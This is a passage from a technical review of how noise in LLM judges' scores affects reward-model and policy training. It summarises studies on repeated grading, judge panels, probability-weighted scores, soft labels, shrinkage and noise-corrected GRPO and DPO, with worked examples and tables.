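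The saving has limited relevance to most logs, because the first step alone took 20,164 gradings and few developers would grade a whole log twenty times. Saha and colleagues also chose their value of δ because it worked well in these same experiments. With a larger δ, which shortened the first step to about 11 gradings per output, the advantage had disappeared by 50,000 gradings.

Another problem is that training usually depends on the average error, not the largest. Under the rule for known variances, every output's average score has a noise variance of (σ₁² + … + σ_K²)/B. Under equal allocation the variances differ, but their mean is the same. The rule therefore makes the noisiest scores more accurate and the least noisy scores less accurate, without changing the average squared error. Allocating gradings in proportion to the noise standard deviation instead of the variance minimises that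 average. In the example of two outputs, this means about 12 and 88 gradings, and it lowers the average variance from 0.020 to 0.013.

Sheng and colleagues tested rules for choosing which training examples to label again. Each example began with three labels, and each label had a 0.6 probability of being correct (p = 0.6). They then added labels either equally across all examples or only to those a rule selected. The figures are averages over the 12 datasets and over the course of labelling.

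| Which examples got more labels | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| All equally | 73.7% |
| Those whose majority label was most doubtful | 76.4% |
| Those the model was least sure about | 78.8% |
| Those doubtful on both counts | 79.5% |

The combined rule beat equal labelling on every dataset. One obvious rule, relabelling the examples with the most evenly mixed labels, failed because it spent most of the budget on a few of them and never returned to examples whose labels were unanimous but wrong. If each label is correct with probability p = 0.6, three labels are all wrong 6.4% of the time.

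The algorithm of Saha and colleagues has a similar weakness when scores are whole numbers or pass/fail verdicts. If an output gets the same score in all its first gradings, its estimated variance is zero and remains zero after inflation. The algorithm then does not grade that output again while any other output has a positive estimate.

### Panels of judges

A developer can ask four judges once each instead of asking one judge four times. This can reduce persistent error as well as noise. Suppose each judge's persistent error has a variance of 1, half of which all the judges share, and scoring noise also has a variance of 1. Averaging four scores from one judge leaves an error variance of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25. Averaging one score from each of four judges leaves 0.5 + (0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.875. Adding more judges would bring the variance closer to 0.5 but not below it, because averaging doesn't reduce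 the error they all share.

The shared part can be very large. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label items from three language-inference datasets, for which many human labels were available. Judged by whether the models' answers were right or wrong, the panel was worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes. If m judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

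m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judges, so two effective votes from 32 judges imply a correlation of about 0.48. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth 2.1.

In reproducing the spread of human opinion on each item, the panel matched 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels, depending on the dataset. The extrapolated maximum for a panel of any size was 4.0 labels.

Choosing judges well helps more than adding more of them. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges, which tended to make the same mistakes. They replaced at most two members of each panel, all ranked among the six most accurate, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised their measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and raised accuracy slightly, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

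Weak judges can also be useful if the developer has some correct labels. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one right 70% of the time, because the developer can reverse its verdicts. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, weighted judges by their record on half of each labelled dataset and then calibrated the probabilities. On all four benchmarks, using every judge gave better probabilities than using only the five most accurate. Without the calibration step, dropping weak judges could improve accuracy. A developer who has no correct labels and simply averages the scores therefore has more reason to drop weak judges.

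### Averaging and better criteria on RewardBench 2

In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) measured how much averaging a judge's repeated scores improves its choices. They used 1,753 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three worse ones. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10, and its choice counted as correct only if the good response scored higher than all three others.

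The trials tested two main ways to improve grading: averaging eight gradings at temperature 1, and adding a sentence to the prompt about what matters for that kind of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. The sentences were finalized before any data was collected.

| Judge | One grading | One grading, added criteria | Average of eight | Average of eight, added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
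| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 74.7% | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 74.1% | 82.7% | 83.4% |

For GPT-5.4, averaging alone added 9.8 percentage points and criteria alone added 3.0. Together they added 11.9, slightly less than the sum. About 70% of the gain from averaging came from the first three gradings. Eight gradings cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges once for reading the prompt when it returns several replies.

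Averaging reduces the random variation in scores, while adding criteria mainly changes the expected score. The average standard deviation between repeated scores was 0.31 points with the added criteria and 0.32 without them. The change in expected scores sometimes made the results worse. With eight gradings, Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3% when the criteria were added.

Much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties, which the benchmark counted as wrong. GPT-5.4's single gradings tied on 20.4% of prompts, and its averages on 4.5%. Among prompts without a tie, accuracy fell from about 90% to 85%, because they now included closer cases. If results on the other prompts didn't change, the averages were correct on about 62% of the prompts where they broke a tie, compared with at most half for a random choice. If the benchmark had broken ties at random, the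 gain could have been anywhere from about 2 to 10 points, depending on how often the good response was among those tied.

The gain can still be useful for a log, because averaging turns some ties into usable preference pairs, though many of the new labels will be wrong. Ties were one reason Landesberg's judge chose poorly among responses. Weighting each possible score by the probability the judge assigns it can also break ties, without repeated grading.

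Weaker judges gained more from averaging. Averaging eight gradings raised accuracy by 14.4 points to 79.2% for GPT-5.4 mini, and by 19.1 points to 71.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. Eight gradings by the mini model cost 1.2 times as much as one by the full model and were clearly more accurate. But as the number of gradings grew, agreement with the full model's choices levelled off at about 79% for mini and about 70% for nano. Some of the remaining disagreement is probably persistent error.

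Lail and Markham also tried using the mini model's variation to decide which responses to send to the full model, but this was not worthwhile. Variation predicted wrong choices only slightly better than chance, and one such scheme reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the cost of a single full-model grading. Variation is a good guide to where regrading will reduce noise, but it is poor at locating the judge's mistakes because a judge can be consistently wrong.

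### Models trained on averaged scores

A direct test would train two models on the same outputs, one using a single score from a judge for each output and the other using the average of several scores from the same judge. No such trial seems to have been published, although the literature is large and one may exist. The case for averaging training scores therefore rests on mathematics and on tests of the judges.

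A judge that grades less accurately can still train a better model. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small models with GRPO, using judges that either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings agreed less often with the majority verdict of three stronger models but produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Across both judges in the study, ratings also led to fewer tied rewards and were usually more repeatable. Averaging repeated scores has the same two effects, so these results are mildly encouraging for it. However, the study changed the scoring scale, not the number of gradings, and many differences between policies were small.

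The closest training trials average scores from different judges, and their results are discouraging. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench. The model scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.307 with the plain average of the two. On science questions, it scored 0.363 with the average, about the same as with each judge separately (0.360 and 0.345).

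Discarding the outputs on which the judges disagreed most worked better. Liu and colleagues gave these outputs the average reward of the rest of their group, so they had no effect on the update. This affected about 5% of the medical outputs and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. But the size of that gain is doubtful. In tests of other thresholds on a smaller set of questions, discarding 2% of outputs lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while discarding 5% raised it to 0.330. Such a small change in the data is unlikely to have such a large effect, so chance differences between training runs may explain much of the pattern. The reported error margins for HealthBench don't include these differences, because they cover only the choice of test questions.

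*EvoLM* (2026) reports a similar result with five small judges. The best policy was trained with a single judge and scored 69.3%, while policies trained with several ways of combining all five scored 66.2% to 67.7%. The paper attributes this to differences in how the judges use the scale. If every judge grades every output, a judge that always scores one point lower does not change the ranking. But a judge whose scores are widely spread has more influence on the average than one whose scores are bunched together, whether or not it is more accurate. Rescaling the judges' scores to the same spread before averaging would remove that imbalance.

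The panel trials suggest that a developer with a good judge should be cautious about adding a weaker one merely to reduce noise. This concern doesn't apply to averaging one judge's repeated scores, which share a scale and an expected score, so the average cannot be pulled towards a worse judge.

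## Trials of smoothing scores

Repeated grading reduces noise but takes extra calls to the judge. Developers can also reduce noise with information they already have, such as the other scores in the log or the judge's probabilities for the scores it did not write. These methods take little extra computation, but most of them add some bias.

### Probability-weighted scores

Just before a judge writes a score, it calculates a probability for each score it could write. A developer can record the mean of these probabilities instead of the score the judge happens to pick. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to scores of 3, 4 and 5, the probability-weighted score is

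0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1

A score sampled from these probabilities has an expected value of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The weighted score equals the expected value, so a single call removes all the sampling noise. Averaging sampled scores would take 49 gradings to reduce the standard deviation to 0.1. At temperature zero the judge would return 4 every time, which is repeatable but 0.1 below the expected value.

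This matters most for close comparisons. Suppose a second answer has the probabilities reversed (0.3, 0.5 and 0.2), so its weighted score is 3.9. At temperature zero, both answers get a 4. If the judge samples one score for each, they tie 37% of the time and the weaker answer wins 24% of the time. The weighted scores always put them in the right order.

The judge also gives some probability to tokens that are not scores, so the developer should rescale the score probabilities to add up to 1. Otherwise, if 10% of the judge's probability is on other tokens, the weighted score will be 10% too low.

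*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) proposed weighted scores because judges usually wrote whole numbers, even when the prompt asked for decimals, which caused many ties. On a set of news summaries, weighting raised GPT-3.5's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401, and GPT-4's from 0.502 to 0.514. But GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 scores, which is ordinary repeated grading. Only the GPT-3.5 result tests weighting by the model's own token probabilities. Other researchers have since adopted this method, including in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses weighted scores from 0 to 100 to measure how harmful a model's answers are.

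Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran the most thorough test in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, comparing the weighted score with the judge's most likely score for four judges and two sets of response pairs with known human preferences. The weighted score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When judges scored each response separately on a scale of 1 to 9, without explaining themselves, weighting raised accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

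Almost all of this gain came from breaking ties, since a tie counted as half right. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the weighted scores were correct on 72% of those. That accounts for 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4 points. Asking for a score out of 99 did not reduce ties, as GPT-4o's most likely scores then tied on 20% of pairs.

The comparison therefore shows that weighting recovers information lost in rounding. It does not measure the benefit of removing sampling noise, because the most likely score has none either. Weighting should be a bigger improvement over the sampled scores that most logs contain.

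### When the judge reasons first

If a judge writes out its reasoning before the score, the score probabilities depend on that particular chain of reasoning. The variance of a sampled score then has two parts:

variance = average variance within a chain + variance between the chains' mean scores

Weighting removes only the variance within a chain. Suppose half of a judge's chains identify a mistake in an answer, and the weighted score is 2 for those chains and 4 for the rest. If the standard deviation within a chain is 0.2, the variance is 0.04 within chains and 1 between them, so weighting removes only about 4% of the total. *G-VEval* (2024), a method for judging image and video captions, points out that one chain is enough if the weighted score hardly varies between chains. It hardly varied in that paper's experiments, but a developer should check this by regrading a sample.

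The probabilities can also make a judge look more certain than it is. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities fell from 10% of the scale to 4% when it wrote a brief explanation first. For judges that gave scores, the weighted score was more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. But weaker judges that named the better of two responses often needed the explanation. Prometheus-2-7B, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without it. These judges date from 2024 or earlier and wrote short explanations, so reasoning may help more in current models that reason at length.

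Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, trained a judge to produce good weighted scores. The judge reads a proposed step in a computer-checked proof, writes a critique, and then gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5 for logic, relevance to the current goal, and clarity. Experts had given decimal scores to about 1,800 training examples. The judge learned to write the critique and the rounded scores. Training also penalized the squared difference between the judge's weighted score and the expert's score, which pushed the mean of the judge's probabilities towards the expert's score.

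| Judge, all built on the same small model | Correlation with experts | Correct rankings | Squared error, logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes whole-number scores | 0.725 | 78.5% | 0.485 |
| Predicts a decimal directly, without a critique | 0.782 | 81.2% | 0.312 |
| Weighted scores, trained with the extra penalty | 0.824 | 84.6% | 0.334 |

The last judge differs from the first in both its training and how the developers read its scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. Rounding to the nearest whole number adds only about 0.08 to the squared error, and the gap between the two judges is 0.15, so the extra training probably helped too. Ji and colleagues did not use the judge to train a policy.

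They also found that sampling the critique at a temperature of 0.7 sometimes changed the weighted score, so they set the temperature to zero. Like a fixed seed, this turns the noise between critiques into persistent error. Averaging the weighted scores from several sampled critiques would reduce the noise but require more calls. Another option is to ask for the score before the critique, so that the score probabilities do not depend on a sampled critique.

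### Soft labels

A soft label records a probability, while a hard label records only the chosen category. If a judge would pass an answer on 70% of gradings, the soft label is 0.7, the probability-weighted score on a scale from 0 to 1. A sampled hard label is 1 or 0 and has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Recording the most likely verdict removes this variance but always gives 1, which is 0.3 too high.

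Soft labels also help with preference pairs. In the earlier example, a judge prefers response A to response B in 64% of gradings. A reward model trained on this soft label minimises

−0.64 log σ(Δ) − 0.36 log σ(−Δ)

where Δ is the reward gap between A and B, and σ here is the logistic function. The minimum is at a gap of about 0.6. A single hard label has no such minimum, which is why a lucky winner got an infinitely high reward in the example by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. Their own remedy is to soften the labels during training by repeatedly mixing in the reward model's predictions.

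*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested soft labels on social-science data. Three language models classified news sentences, online comments or reports of protests by writing a probability for each possible category. Wang and Li used either these probabilities or the most likely category to estimate quantities such as how much more opinion appears in partisan news outlets than in centrist ones. They compared these estimates with those from human labels for the whole dataset.

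Soft labels gave more accurate estimates than hard labels in only five of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the worst case, the typical error was 16.8 percentage points with soft labels and 12.3 with hard ones. Correcting the estimates with human labels for at most a few hundred texts changed the results. The simplest correction measures the difference between the human and model labels in that sample and uses it to adjust the estimate for the whole dataset. With this correction, soft labels were better in all nine combinations and reduced the typical error by 3% to 21%. With a more elaborate correction, which learns to predict the human labels, soft labels were also better in all nine, but by only 1% to 4%.

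A plausible explanation is that the probabilities contained useful information but were poorly calibrated. For example, among news sentences that a model labelled as factual, more human coders agreed with the label when the model's output probability was higher. The human labels corrected the calibration and preserved the extra information. A developer with a graded log should probably also use human labels to correct the calibration before relying on soft labels. However, the study is only indirect evidence about training because it fitted regressions to the labels rather than training policies. Its models also output their probabilities as written numbers, which may differ from their token probabilities.

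### Label smoothing

In label smoothing, the developer chooses an amount, such as 0.1, and changes every 1 in the log to 0.9 and every 0 to 0.1. The method doesn't require probabilities from the judge.

Smoothing leaves the labels no more reliable. In this example it reduces both the noise and the real differences between outputs by 20%, so their ratio stays the same. It also biases value estimates. The estimate for an output that passes 80% of the time tends towards 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74 rather than 0.8, however much data there is.

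Smoothing helps by limiting what a model can learn from one label. With labels of 0.9, the best-fitting reward gap for a preference pair is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so repeated passes over a wrong label can no longer widen the gap indefinitely. But the limit is the same for every pair, however close the two scores were.

If the log contains the scores, the developer can do better by setting each label according to the score gap. The probabilities in the earlier table of score gaps could serve as soft labels without new grading. They rise from 52% for a gap of 0.1 points to 93% for a gap of 3 points. They account for noise but not for persistent error, so they are too confident if the judge is biased.

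### Shrinking scores towards the mean

Shrinkage uses the rest of the log to improve each score. It applies the formula from the analysis of the winner's curse:

shrunk score = μ + λ(s − μ)

where s is the recorded score, μ is the mean score of comparable outputs and λ is the reliability. The score moves towards the mean by a fraction 1 − λ of the distance. Suppose the mean is 6, expected scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Reliability is then 4/5, or 0.8, and a recorded 9 becomes 8.4.

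In this example, shrinkage reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.8, but it raises the error for some outputs. If an output has an expected score of 6, its average squared error falls to 0.64. If its expected score is 10, the shrunk scores average 9.2 and the average squared error rises to 1.28. Shrinkage lowers the error for outputs with expected scores within three points of the mean, about 87% of outputs if expected scores are normally distributed.

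Shrinkage also corrects the winner's curse, because the formula gives the average expected score of outputs with the same recorded score. In the earlier group of eight with a reliability of 0.5, the winner's recorded score was on average 2.01 points above the mean. Shrinkage halves this to 1.01 points, which is how far the winner's expected score was above the mean on average. The correction works for a group of any size. *SAGE* (2026) applies shrinkage to a system that rewrites prompts and keeps the best version. Noise was larger than the real differences between versions, so the formula moved measured gains more than halfway to the mean.

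If all the scores are equally reliable, shrinkage does not change their order, so the same output still wins. This leaves one cost of noise untouched, as an identity from Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, makes clear:

overstatement of the winner − overstatement of the best option = regret

Regret is the loss from choosing the wrong option. In the group of eight, the winner's recorded score is 1.00 points above its own expected score and 0.59 points above the best output's expected score, so regret is 0.41 points. Shrinkage removes the 1.00-point overstatement but not the regret, because the same output still wins. Likewise, it doesn't change preference pairs from equally reliable scores, or GRPO's advantages when all the scores in a group shrink by the same fraction.

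Shrinking scores toward the mean can change their order if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose the mean is 6, one output got a 9 on a single grading with a reliability of 0.5, and another averaged 8.5 over four gradings with a reliability of 0.8. Their shrunk scores are 7.5 and 8.0, so the second output is the better choice.

### What shrinkage assumes

Scores should be shrunk towards the mean of outputs that are really comparable. Suppose responses to a hard prompt average 4 and the whole log averages 6. A response to that prompt with a recorded score of 6 stays at 6 when shrunk towards the log's mean, but falls to 5.2 when shrunk towards the prompt's mean with the within-prompt reliability of 62% from the earlier example. The prompt's mean is usually the better choice, but it is noisy too when there are only a few responses per prompt.

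The developer also has to know the reliability, which requires grading a sample of outputs at least twice. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that methods of this kind are sensitive to assumptions about the spread of true values, perhaps especially after selection.

The shape of that spread matters as well. Walters notes in *Empirical Bayes Methods* that the formula has the lowest squared error of any linear correction, even if the true values are not normally distributed. But a linear correction can be very poor for an exceptional output. Suppose 99 candidates are equally good and one is five points better, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The expected scores have a variance of only about 0.25, so reliability is 0.2, and shrinkage reduces the best candidate's lead from five points to about one, even though a five-point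 lead could hardly be due to luck.

Berman and colleagues found in simulated experiments that no correction was always best. The uncorrected estimate was best when the options differed greatly, but choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on another worked better when the options were similar.

*Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a more flexible correction. For normally distributed noise with variance σ², the estimate is

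s + σ² × (slope of the log density of recorded scores at s)

If the expected scores are normally distributed, this correction gives the same answer as ordinary shrinkage. Otherwise, it depends on the actual distribution of scores, so it could leave an isolated high score almost unchanged. But a log contains few extreme scores, so the slope is hardest to estimate at the highest scores.

### How much bias each method adds

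The table applies the methods to the answer for which the judge gave scores of 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The calculations assume that the judge does not reason before scoring, that comparable answers average 3.5, and that a sampled score has a reliability of 0.5. Bias is the average recorded value minus the expected score of 4.1.

| Recorded value | Bias | Variance | Squared error |
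|---|---|---|---|
| One sampled score | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average of four sampled scores | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Most likely score | −0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Probability-weighted score | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled score, shrunk towards 3.5 | −0.30 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Sampled score, moved 10% towards the middle of the scale | −0.11 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The weighted score is the best choice here, though letting the judge reason would add back the variance between its reasoning chains. Shrinkage is useful for an old log whose judge's probabilities are no longer available. It removes as much variance as three extra gradings, but its bias makes the total error larger.

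Shrinkage can reduce the squared error of each score without making it a better training target. A value estimate already averages the noise over many outputs, but more data does not remove the bias that shrinkage adds. If a developer shrinks every target, the output above with an expected score of 10 gets a value estimate of 9.2, even from a very large log. It is usually better to fit the value estimate to the original scores, and use shrinkage to report how good one selected output is or to decide whether it passes a threshold.

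### Policies trained on smoother scores

There is little direct evidence that smoothing improves a trained policy. Wang and colleagues mention two earlier studies that trained models on judges' probabilities, but neither compared those models with ones trained on the judges' written verdicts.

Zhang and colleagues' study of judge protocols provides some indirect evidence. The advantage of 0–10 ratings over true/false verdicts, described earlier, appeared with the stronger of two training judges. With the weaker one, ratings produced the better policy in only three of eight comparisons. The study also tested the effects of changing the order of the verdict and the critique, and of having the judge assess all the criteria in one call.

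| Change to the judge | Tied rewards | Comparisons with a better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings instead of true/false verdicts | Fewer in 8 of 8 settings | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before the critique instead of after it | More in 6 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call instead of separate calls | More in 7 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

Putting the verdict first had the best record of the three changes, even though it can produce more ties. In one setting, dropping the critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35% to 69% and the share of groups with no difference in reward from 6% to 39%, but the policies scored about the same. They should have scored worse if ties were the main obstacle to learning. Breaking ties is therefore not enough to make a score more useful for training.

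The results for stability are similar. Judges that gave only a verdict were the most repeatable, but they produced the best policy in just three of 16 settings. Ratings were more repeatable than true/false verdicts in seven of eight settings, but part of this difference comes from how repeatability is measured. A 7 followed by an 8 counts as 90% agreement, whereas "true" followed by "false" counts as none.

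Putting the verdict first worked well, which is still encouraging for probability-weighted scores because the verdict's probabilities then don't depend on a sampled critique. However, Zhang and colleagues used the written verdicts, so they did not test this advantage.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained policies on probabilities. They fitted a "probe", a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether GPT-4o would judge that a response met a criterion. The reward was the weighted average of these probabilities across the criteria. They used each judge to train the same 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions, and GPT-4o graded the results. The policy scored 0.232 before training.

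| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (F1) | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

A probe produced the best policy, but the most accurate probe produced the worst one, below even the policy trained on written verdicts. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many responses nearly the same extreme reward, which left GRPO little to learn from. If training divided rewards by the group's standard deviation, it would also have magnified the tiny remaining differences, including any persistent error. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern.

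These results do not isolate the effect of smoothing, because the probes had learned from GPT-4o's labels and the judge that wrote verdicts had not. They do suggest checking the probabilities before training on them. If most are close to 0 or 1, the smooth score contains little more information than a verdict.

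## Trials of modelling the noise

Developers who know how an evaluator errs can account for its errors in training. The methods below estimate error rates or noise variances, then use them to correct or weight the scores.

### Backward correction

Random errors in pass/fail verdicts narrow the gap between the expected scores of good and bad outputs from 1 to J. A simple formula moves those expected scores back to 1 and 0:

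corrected score = (recorded score − false-positive rate) / J

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, J is 0.7. A pass becomes 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a fail becomes −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. The corrected scores are right on average:

- good output: 0.8 × (0.9/0.7) + 0.2 × (−0.1/0.7) = 1
- bad output: 0.1 × (0.9/0.7) + 0.9 × (−0.1/0.7) = 0

Dividing by J also multiplies the noise variance by 1/J², which is a factor of 2 in this example and 25 when J is 0.2.

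*Noise-corrected GRPO* credits this method, called backward correction, to Natarajan and colleagues (2013), who showed how to transform any loss function so that its average over noisy labels equals the original loss on the correct labels.

If the error rates are the same for the whole log, the correction shifts and stretches every score in the same way, so it adds no information and leaves reliability and the ranking of outputs unchanged. With a value estimate fitted by squared error, a developer can usually train on the raw verdicts and correct the predictions afterwards. In Yuan's experiment with 20% flips, for example, the correction turns the model's average confidence of 0.743 into (0.743 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.905, close to its true accuracy.

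The correction is more useful when a log combines evaluators with different error rates. Suppose a strict evaluator wrongly fails 40% of good outputs and never passes a bad one, while a lenient evaluator wrongly passes 40% of bad outputs and never fails a good one. After correction, a pass from the strict evaluator scores 1.67 and a fail scores 0, while a pass from the lenient evaluator scores 1 and a fail scores −0.67. The strict evaluator's passes score higher because they are better evidence that an output is good.

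### Forward correction

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds backward correction to GRPO and proposes a forward correction that needs only the false-negative rate. The forward correction reweights the verdicts in each update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would without noise.

If f is the false-negative rate, weights of f for a pass and −(1 − f) for a fail have this property. With f = 0.2, a good output has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. With a false-positive rate of 0.1, a bad output has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J. Training therefore makes bad outputs less probable, and good outputs become more probable because the probabilities add up to 1. The weights are not divided by J, so a poor evaluator does not make them huge. In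 experiments by Cai and colleagues, forward correction learned faster than backward correction and was more stable under heavy noise.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, rechecking about 10% of the rejections was enough. Suppose the checker passes 300 of 1,000 outputs, all of them good, and 10% of its 700 rejections are also good. It has then wrongly rejected 70 of 370 good outputs, or 19%. But if the small model accepts those 70 and also 10% of the 630 bad outputs, it will find 133 apparent mistakes, and the estimate will be 31%. This is a realistic concern, because a language-model verifier wrongly passed 33.6% of bad answers when Cai and colleagues tested it on MATH-500.

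Gupta and Joshi report that forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Correcting GRPO

*Noise-corrected GRPO* tested backward correction with known error rates. It trained two small models on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO and randomly flipped the verdict on each new output. The table shows accuracy after training.

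| False-positive and false-negative rates | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 5%, 15% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 10%, 20% | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 20%, 30% | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 30%, 40% | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 40%, 50% | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

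The correction helped in all ten settings, and in six more with larger models and harder problems. But it often recovered only part of the loss. At error rates of 30% and 40%, it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the harder problems from 24.9% to 31.6%, compared with 52.2% without noise.

Three corrected Llama runs did better than the run without noise. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, but chance differences between runs could explain the result too.

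It is also unclear how much the correction itself contributes. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which cancels the correction's subtraction of the false-positive rate. If the whole dataset shares one pair of error rates, the correction then only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. A developer could get the same update from uncorrected scores by multiplying the KL penalty by J and the learning rate by 1/J. Tuning these two settings directly might therefore work as well as estimating the error rates.

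In standard GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels even the factor of 1/J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation the group would have without noise. It calculates the variance of the corrected scores and subtracts the part due to flips. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and a group in which half the outputs are good, the corrected scores have a variance of about 0.505. Subtracting the 0.255 due to flips leaves the true variance of 0.25. In small groups the variance estimate can be negative, so the method sets a minimum. If the minimum is tiny, such a group will get very large advantages.

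### Error rates of real reward models

*Noise-corrected GRPO* also used real reward models, whose scores it converted to passes and fails. To estimate their error rates on GSM8K, it set aside 20% of the training problems and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make them incorrect, which gave about 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers. One reward model passed 21.6% of the incorrect answers and failed 32.4% of the correct ones. Another passed 2.0% of the incorrect answers and failed 39.2% of the correct ones.

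With samples of this size, chance error in J is only about ±0.04. A bigger problem may be that answers with altered numbers are easier to reject than the policy's own mistakes, so the estimated false-positive rate could be too low.

With Dr. GRPO, correcting for the noise raised GSM8K accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points across two policies and two reward models. On programming problems, where the reward model passed 53% of bad outputs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

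The results for standard GRPO suggest how much accuracy varies by chance. Correcting the scores but keeping the usual division should change nothing, because the division cancels the correction. Yet accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and rose from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The fall is more likely due to chance, although the paper treats it as evidence that the adjusted divisor is necessary. The full method's gains of 2.7 and 2.8 points are smaller than this 3.7-point fall.

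### When the rates are wrong or vary

If the developer's estimates are wrong, the gap between the corrected scores of good and bad outputs is the true J divided by the estimated J, instead of 1. Suppose the true rates are 0.1 and 0.2 but the developer assumes 0.05 and 0.15. Good outputs then average 0.94 and bad ones 0.06. In Dr. GRPO, this error changes only the size of the updates.

Error rates that differ between outputs are more harmful. For example, a judge might pass 30% of bad long answers and 10% of bad short ones, and fail 20% of good answers of either length. If the developer corrects every score using the average false-positive rate of 20%, the preference for long answers remains, because bad long answers average +0.17 and bad short ones −0.17.

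Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true error rates and tested it on a dataset in which half the reference answers were wrong. It did not consistently beat plain GRPO, and it scored at least 3 points below a model trained on correct answers. It also failed to compensate for real annotation mistakes in database queries, where models scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than with the corrected data. One model did significantly worse with forward correction than with plain GRPO.

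The theory predicts this, because J is zero or negative for a question with a wrong reference answer. A correction based on the average J cannot reverse the update for that question, and dividing by that average strengthens the push towards the wrong answer. The developer has to find and fix the wrong reference answers.

### Robust preference training

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied backward correction to logged preference pairs. If each label is flipped with probability ε, J is 1 − 2ε, and the corrected loss is

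[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. Suppose output A would beat output B in 90% of comparisons without flips, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. With 20% flips, A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons, and ordinary training learns a gap of 1.05. Label smoothing with ε = 0.2 reduces the gap further, to 0.59, while the corrected loss restores it to 2.20. All three methods put A ahead of B, so the correction again mostly affects the size of the gap.

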